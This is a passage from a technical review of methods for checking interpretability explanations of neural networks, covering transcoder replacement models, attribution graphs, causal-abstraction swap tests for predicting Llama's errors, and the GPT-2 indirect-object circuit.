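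That figure comes from a selected set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding the easy tokens makes the test harder than one on ordinary text. But since the original was right every time, a baseline that knew the actual next token would score 100%. The 50% measures how much of the original's ability the copy retains, but it doesn't show that the copy is a good way to predict the original's output.

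To correct the copy for a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original on it, measure what the features miss at each layer and token, and add the difference back as a fixed error term. They also fix the copy's attention patterns to those of the original. The result, called a local replacement model, matches the original exactly on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. These terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so the exact match is guaranteed by construction and provides no evidence about the mechanism.

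A local replacement model can predict the wrong output when a researcher switches off a feature. Suppose a layer's output is 10 and two active features contribute 6 and 3, so the error term is 1. If the researcher switches off the first feature, the model keeps the error term fixed and predicts 3 + 1 = 4. But the error of 1 may have come from the same part of the computation as the 6, in which case the original's output would be 3.

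### Attribution graphs and their tests

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a local replacement model reaches its output on one prompt. It contains the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs, with arrows showing how they affect one another. The strength of an arrow from a feature is the feature's activation times a weight, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. Even short prompts can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, which lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%, and then group similar features by hand.

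No arrows lead into an error term, so the explanation stops there. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back through features to the prompt's tokens. For one prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

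Anyone who knows some geography could predict the answer, but the graph also predicts what will happen if someone changes the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although some that were not US states needed a stronger edit.

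Some parts of these tests are easier to pass than others. When Lindsey and colleagues edit a feature, they fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so the feature's direct effects on other features within that range are certain to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not fit the labels to the results.

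Other choices also made the tests more likely to succeed. To suppress a feature, the researchers often had to push it well below zero, because setting it to zero had too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues also tried editing up to different layers and typically reported the layer that gave the largest effect. The tests are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

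An addition problem shows how a prediction can be partly right. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91.

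The same researchers also checked the 18-layer model more systematically. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured the effects on later features. The rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Another check made the same changes to the activations of the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders reproduced ordinary activations more accurately but predicted the effects of these changes slightly less accurately.

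### Planning a rhyme

In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, because a language model produces one token at a time.

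Someone who knew only how Haiku was trained could have predicted that the lines would rhyme. The graph led to the more specific prediction that changing these features at the line break would change the last word. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem. This affected the probability of the last word when they did it at the line break, but not at the other positions they tried. General damage to the model would not explain why the position mattered so much.

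The test is similar to editing the Sokoban network's map of future moves, but it gives less evidence of how often planning occurs. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either Haiku did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they mostly report the successes.

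### Computations that the graphs miss

The graphs use the original model's attention patterns, so they cannot explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it did not show how Haiku identified that option as correct. The researchers also held attention patterns fixed in their intervention tests, so the results do not show what would happen if an edit could change those patterns.

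Unusual inputs are another weakness. In one prompt, a user asked for malware in scrambled capital and small letters, and Haiku refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. They think the transcoder performed badly because the prompt was so unlike its training data. The bracket copies failed similarly on new patterns, but here the large error terms show that the explanation is incomplete.

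Cross-layer features also weaken Olah's argument about matching every step. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original network strengthens the signal gradually, the copy computes the same layer outputs differently. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could behave differently from the original on other inputs.

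### Fidelity in 2026

Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems. Recent scores depend heavily on the test. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement model for a 0.6-billion-weight language model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 50%, because the models, transcoders and prompts all differed.

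The paper concludes from the 98.7% that a poor transcoder cannot be why it failed to find a particular kind of circuit in this small model. Matching outputs are too weak to support that conclusion. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, comparing outputs is a behavioural test and cannot distinguish between mechanisms that behave alike. This problem was already known from small arithmetic networks.

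*DifFRACT* (2026) tested a replacement model without error terms on the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. The researchers replaced all 32 of its MLPs at once and generated images from 512 prompts. The copy's images kept the overall composition, object positions and style of the originals, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Such a copy could be useful for predicting an image's layout.

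Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that copying a layer's outputs more accurately does not always reproduce the model's behaviour better. They simplified Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and adding a trained linear correction. Compared with transcoders, this copy reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately but matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely. The same pattern appeared in other models.

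Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders better than neurons on both measures, and Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result when they left out the correction. The correction had an advantage over transcoders that learn only to reproduce layer outputs, because they trained it partly to match the next-token probabilities. But when they added more terms to their copy, it reproduced the layers' outputs better without matching the original's probabilities any better. Some of what a transcoder learns may therefore have little to do with the model's behaviour.

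Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that some features in 13 published transcoders closely match a single neuron in the original model. In the later layers, these "neuron features" are a minority of features but often account for about half or more of the activity. When they compared Jacobians, as Olah had suggested, the transcoders' responses matched the original layer's mainly where neuron features were responsible.

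Neuron features were also much more likely to reappear when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start. We can use their counts for one layer of Gemma 3 4B to calculate the shares that reappeared.

| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features that reappeared | Other features that reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | about 9% |
| 1 million | 91% | about 1% |

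A feature that appears in only one training run is doubtful evidence of a mechanism in the original model, though it could still be part of a valid description, because the same computation can sometimes be divided in several ways. The mismatch in Jacobians is more serious, because the transcoder wrongly predicts the effects of small changes to the layer's input.

Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. The Gemma Scope family of transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons at the numbers of active features researchers normally use. Shabalin and Piotrowski still found neuron-based graphs useful, and used one to identify features related to distress in a larger Gemma model.

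## Predicting a language model's right and wrong answers from internal variables

Simplified copies of a network often stop matching it when its inputs change. An account of only part of the mechanism may still be useful in such cases if it helps people notice when the network is no longer working in its usual way. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used high-level causal models from earlier research to predict whether Llama's answers to altered questions were correct.

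### Swapping a comparison between two questions

One task asks whether an item's price lies within a range. The causal model has two intermediate variables and a rule:

- P: the price is above the lower limit.
- Q: the price is below the upper limit.
- The answer is "yes" if P and Q are both true.

Suppose Llama is asked two questions about whether an item's cost falls within a range. P means the cost is at least the minimum, and Q means it is at most the maximum. In one question, the range is $5 to $10 and the item costs $7, so P and Q are true and the answer is "yes". In the other, the range is $8 to $15 and the item costs $6, so P is false, Q is true and the answer is "no". A researcher copies the activations that stand for P from the $6 question into the $7 question. P should now be false while Q stays true, so the causal model predicts "no". If Llama's answer changes to "no", the prediction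 was correct. Copying the activations for Q instead should not change the answer, because Q is true in both questions.

Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps that a causal model predicts correctly, also needs a baseline. If the price is equally likely to be below, inside or above the range, swapping P should change the answer in only three of the nine ways to pair two questions. A researcher who picked activations with no effect on the answer would therefore score 67%.

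A variable like P rarely sits in a single neuron. Huang and colleagues located it with distributed alignment search, which looks for weighted sums of a layer's activations and adjusts the weights until swaps produce the predicted answers. They trained the search on 10,000 pairs of questions that Llama had answered correctly. The search worked best for P in layers 8 to 10 and for Q in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-dollar part of the item's price.

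### Two ways to predict whether an answer is right

Another task shows how Huang and colleagues used these variables. Llama has to complete a record with the country of a given city, and the causal model is a chain from city to country to answer. The method they call counterfactual simulation has four steps:

- Collect questions that Llama answers correctly.
- Give Llama a new question. Record its answer, say "Peru", and the activations that hold the country variable.
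- Run Llama on several of the earlier questions, such as one about Kyoto, with their country activations replaced by the new ones.
- Measure how often, or with what probability, Llama now answers "Peru".

The copied activations should produce "Peru" in almost any of the earlier questions if Llama computed the country in its usual way, but they will often fail if "Peru" came from something else, such as another city in the prompt. A high score therefore predicts that the original answer was right. When a causal model has several variables, as in the price task, the researchers test each one separately.

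This method can be used without knowing the right answer, but that limits which errors it can detect. If Llama has learned the wrong country for a city and retrieves it in the usual way, the swaps will succeed and the method will wrongly predict that Llama's answer is correct.

The other method, value probing, uses no swaps. It trains a simple classifier to predict the variable's value from its activations, using questions that Llama answered correctly. The score for a new question is the highest probability the classifier gives to any value. If the classifier gives P a 98% chance of being true, the activations resemble those from the earlier questions. A 55% chance means they lie near the boundary between true and false, so Llama's answer is more doubtful.

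Both methods require Llama to process the question first, and counterfactual simulation also uses Llama's answer. They can therefore help someone decide whether to trust an answer, but they don't predict what Llama will output for a question it hasn't processed.

### Results on altered questions

Huang and colleagues compared their methods with Llama's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer. They also trained probes on Llama's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. Unlike the two causal methods, these probes need examples of wrong answers.

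The score, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Half the test answers were wrong, so a method could not do well just by predicting that Llama would always be right.

The five tasks were judging price ranges, finding the name that appears only once in a sentence, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, and following an instruction to pretend not to know about Harry Potter. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation scored highest on the name task (0.999) and the city task (0.924). On the price task, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.955 compared with 0.907).

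The researchers then varied each task in two ways that made Llama less accurate without changing the task itself. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of these 10 shifts, and the researchers report that it improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table shows seven of the shifts. Each row uses the best result from four versions of the confidence baseline, which favours that baseline.

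| Altered questions | Confidence | Probe on last token | Probe on causal variables | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names: in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Cities: record in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Cities: both examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
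| Multiple choice: misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation's lead over confidence was large for prices and Chinese names but often small elsewhere. On the reworded Harry Potter request, its score varied between samples by more than its lead. Value probing was less reliable and scored only 0.611 on Chinese names.

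When the researchers reworded the name task, the score of an ordinary probe on the last token fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Many activations differ between right and wrong answers to familiar questions without helping to produce the answer, and these differences may disappear when the wording changes. On prices and Chinese names, even probes that used the causal variables' activations did much worse than swaps of the same variables.

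In the city task, the advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence depended on the size of the shift. Each prompt began with two completed records for cities in the same country and ended with a question about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, Llama was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.933 and 0.932. With examples from Suriname, Llama was right 72% of the time, and confidence scored 0.739 while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

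Counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 on ordinary MMLU questions, below the 0.810 for confidence. The exam covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, but the causal model's only variable was the position of the chosen option, so it left out how Llama chooses that option. Counterfactual simulation did better than confidence when the researchers added a false fifth option claiming that the answer was A, perhaps because this interfered with the choice of position, which the causal model covers.

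Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of compute, since checking an answer with 20 swaps requires about 20 extra runs. Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-weight version of Llama for this reason. Confidence alone scored 0.898 on the city task with that model, so it is unclear how much the swaps would improve predictions for larger language models.

### When a better swap score stops helping

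Huang and colleagues also compared many candidate locations for each variable. Locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted Llama's errors better. Once the accuracy was close to 1, further increases did not improve the predictions, and some locations in early layers predicted errors poorly despite excellent intervention accuracy.

Huang and colleagues think Llama computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the price task, for example, an early layer might hold the item's price. Swapping the price would reliably change the answer, but the layer would represent the price just as clearly when Llama later compared it incorrectly with the limits. Predicting errors requires a variable whose value is wrong when the answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that when two locations have similar swap scores, researchers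 should prefer the one that better predicts whether answers are correct.

### An algorithm that fails where the network succeeds

The name task comes from earlier research on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The right answer is "Anna", the indirect object, rather than "Tom", the subject. Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

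Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the circuit's algorithm in three steps: find all the names, remove any that appear more than once, and output the one that is left. The heads carry this out roughly as follows:

- At the second "Tom", duplicate-token heads look back to the first one and signal that the name has appeared before. Induction heads produce a similar signal by another route.
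- At the end of the sentence, inhibition heads pick up the signal and steer later heads away from "Tom".
- Name-mover heads attend to "Anna" and copy it to the output.

Even on ordinary sentences, the three-step algorithm predicts none of GPT-2 small's errors, because it always gives the right name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured the model's accuracy at 79.7%, so these errors make up about a fifth of its answers.

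Nainani and colleagues then changed the sentences so that the algorithm would fail. If "Anna was happy" comes before Tom gives away the ball, both names appear twice, and removing repeated names leaves nothing to output. If Anna appears three times, an algorithm that removes the most repeated name should answer "Tom". GPT-2 small still favoured "Anna" in both cases.

They also tested the circuit alone by keeping its heads and connections and replacing the network's other activations with averages. The table converts their average scores into the probability of the right name when the only choices are the two names in the sentence.

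| Times the right name appears | Three-step algorithm | Full network | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Right name | 97% | 96% |
| Twice | No answer | 89% | 94% |
| Three times | Wrong name | 77% | 96% |

The isolated circuit did better than the network because of how the researchers isolated it. In the original sentences only the subject appears twice, so the circuit's only connection from the words to its duplicate-token heads starts at the second "Tom". The researchers cut all other connections, so the second "Anna" cannot reach those heads and the circuit can only steer away from "Tom". One inhibition head attends about equally to the second mention of each name in the full network, but more than twice as much to "Tom" in the isolated circuit.

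Nainani and colleagues repaired the circuit by adding ten connections for the second "Anna" and another ten for the third. They didn't need to add any heads. The original circuit's preference for the right name, measured in log odds, was larger than the network's by 29% with two mentions and by 159% with three. The repaired circuits' preference was smaller than the network's by a little under a quarter.

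This does not explain how the network selects which repeated name to suppress. Some inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "Tom" even in the full network, which helps explain why the network usually succeeds. Another head favours whichever name came first, and the network does better when that is the right name. Nainani and colleagues leave a fuller explanation to later research.

The list of heads was therefore more useful for predicting how the model handles the new sentences than the summary of what the heads do. The same heads mattered, but anyone applying the three steps would have wrongly predicted failure. Running the isolated circuit would have produced the right name, though partly for a reason that does not apply to the full network.

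Huang and colleagues' causal model of the name task in Llama has a variable for whether the first or the second name is the answer, but doesn't specify how Llama sets that variable. This omission may have helped the causal model work on Chinese names. But because of it, nobody could have used the causal model to predict which new sentences Llama would get wrong without running Llama on them.

### Different causal models for different inputs

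A causal model that predicts the results of 70% of swaps is hard to interpret, because it could describe most inputs well or be misleading about all of them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this by using different causal models for different inputs.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small further until it could add any three whole numbers from 1 to 10, then tested several hypotheses about what each layer holds. One hypothesis is that a layer has added the first two numbers but not the third. Suppose the model is computing 2 + 5 + 4, and the researchers replace that layer's partial sum with the one from 7 + 1 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, this replaces 7 with 8, and the model should answer 8 + 4 = 12. If the layer has added the last two numbers instead, this replaces 9 with 4, and the model should answer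 2 + 4 = 6.

Up to layer 4, the results of the swaps were consistent with the network still holding the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In the layers between, every informative hypothesis was right for some swaps and wrong for others, which suggests that the network doesn't compute the sum in clear steps.

For one of these layers, Pîslar and colleagues assigned each causal model as many of the 1,000 possible sums as they could while keeping its swap accuracy at or above a chosen level. They assigned the remaining sums to a trivial model whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. The trivial model predicts every swap correctly but does not show how the network adds, so they report both interchange intervention accuracy and the share of inputs that have a non-trivial causal model.

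Combinations of causal models explained more inputs at high accuracy than single models did. In a second task, GPT-2 small had to evaluate 64 logical expressions made with "and", "or" and "not". At a required accuracy of 100%, two causal models that each covered at most half the expressions together covered 75%, and another combination covered 88%. At a required accuracy of 80%, any single causal model could cover all the expressions, so coverage is hard to interpret without knowing the required accuracy.

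Pîslar and colleagues assigned inputs to the causal models in these combinations by looking at the results of swaps between those inputs. To predict the result of a new swap, a researcher would also need a rule for choosing the causal model from the input alone.

### Mappings that make the test trivial

So far, each variable in the causal model has stood for weighted sums of activations. Networks may also store information in more complicated ways, and causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, allows more complicated mappings between variables and activations. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that using them may make the analysis vacuous.

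In the price task, this can happen at a layer that holds only the two limits and the item's price, before the network has compared them. An unrestricted mapping can do the comparison itself, computing from the three numbers whether P is true. To make P false in the question with a range of $5 to $10 and an item at $7, it changes the price to $3. The rest of the network then outputs "no", as the causal model predicts. With a suitable rule for every case, the causal model would predict all swaps correctly for any network that answers price questions correctly, even though this layer contains no variable P. Many other algorithms for the task would pass in the same way.

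Researchers can avoid this by allowing only weighted sums, but they may then miss variables that the network stores differently. Huang and colleagues accept this risk and leave it to experiments to determine how widely the simpler mappings work. Their error-prediction test would also help expose a trivial mapping. In the example, the three numbers are intact whether or not the network then compares them correctly, so the mapping would get a perfect swap score but be of little use for predicting mistakes.

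Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the causal model from measurements, so no expert has to propose one. Many causal models could fit the same measurements, so they assume that a few hidden factors carry all the influence between activations. They also assume each factor has some activations that affect only it and some that only it affects. They prove that, under these assumptions, the factors are unique apart from simple relabelling. This gives a principled way to choose a causal model, but only for networks that satisfy the assumptions.

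### Faults that a swap score can miss

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than thirty scores could be used to distinguish true explanations of a system from false ones. They built ten systems with known explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a computer processor and a transformer compiled from a short program, and made false explanations for each.

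Scores based on interventions did best overall, but interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of six subtle faults in separate experiments. This measure compares only final outputs, so it can miss a mistake in an intermediate variable. It also doesn't test whether the parts left out of an explanation have no effect.

Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement called the causal abstraction error. To compute it, they change one or more variables in the explanation, make matching changes in the system, and measure how far the results differ. In some trials, they also disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If the result changes, the explanation has omitted something that matters. The score detected all six faults, but missed two without these disturbances.

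The same researchers designed both the score and the benchmark, and they already knew the algorithm of the only neural network in the benchmark. The score might also have missed the fault in GPT-2 small's name circuit, because the missing connections have little effect on the original sentences. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions on mappings reduce but do not eliminate the problem of trivial explanations.

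Rare faults take many interventions to find with any of these scores. In the compiled transformer, which ranks the numbers in a list, a false explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. This happens one time in 12 for a list of 12 numbers, and detecting the fault 95% of the time took about 30 interventions. In general, the number of interventions needed is inversely proportional to how often the explanation is wrong, so an explanation that was wrong for one input in 10,000 would require about 25,000.

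Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with the uncertainty in the scores. Researchers often look at results while a test is running and stop when they seem good enough, which makes ordinary margins of error too optimistic. One solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose a researcher wants to rule out an error rate of 10% or more:

- Start with a stake of 1.
- Multiply it by 1.05 after each correct prediction and by 0.55 after each wrong one.
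- Stop when the stake reaches 20.

With a true error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the researcher gains nothing on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. If every prediction is correct, the stake reaches 20 after 62 predictions.

Asiaee's method adjusts the size of the bets as results come in. It took 64 tests to establish that a compressed network for recognising handwritten digits agreed with the original on at least 90% of swaps, while a simpler method took 1,141.

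The result applies only to the kind of swap tested. The compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Reports of a swap score therefore need to describe the swaps, just as reports of a same-answer score need to describe the inputs.

Asiaee also tested circuits for GPT-2 small's name task by copying their activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one. Copying 13 heads restored 97.2% of the preference for the right name. Copying just three name-mover heads restored 96.4%, and 110 tests were enough to establish that the true figure was at least 90%. But name-mover heads act at the end of the process, so copying their activations restores the answer without testing how the network found it. Asiaee likewise notes that the method measures how precisely researchers know a score,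 but not whether that score captures the right mechanism.
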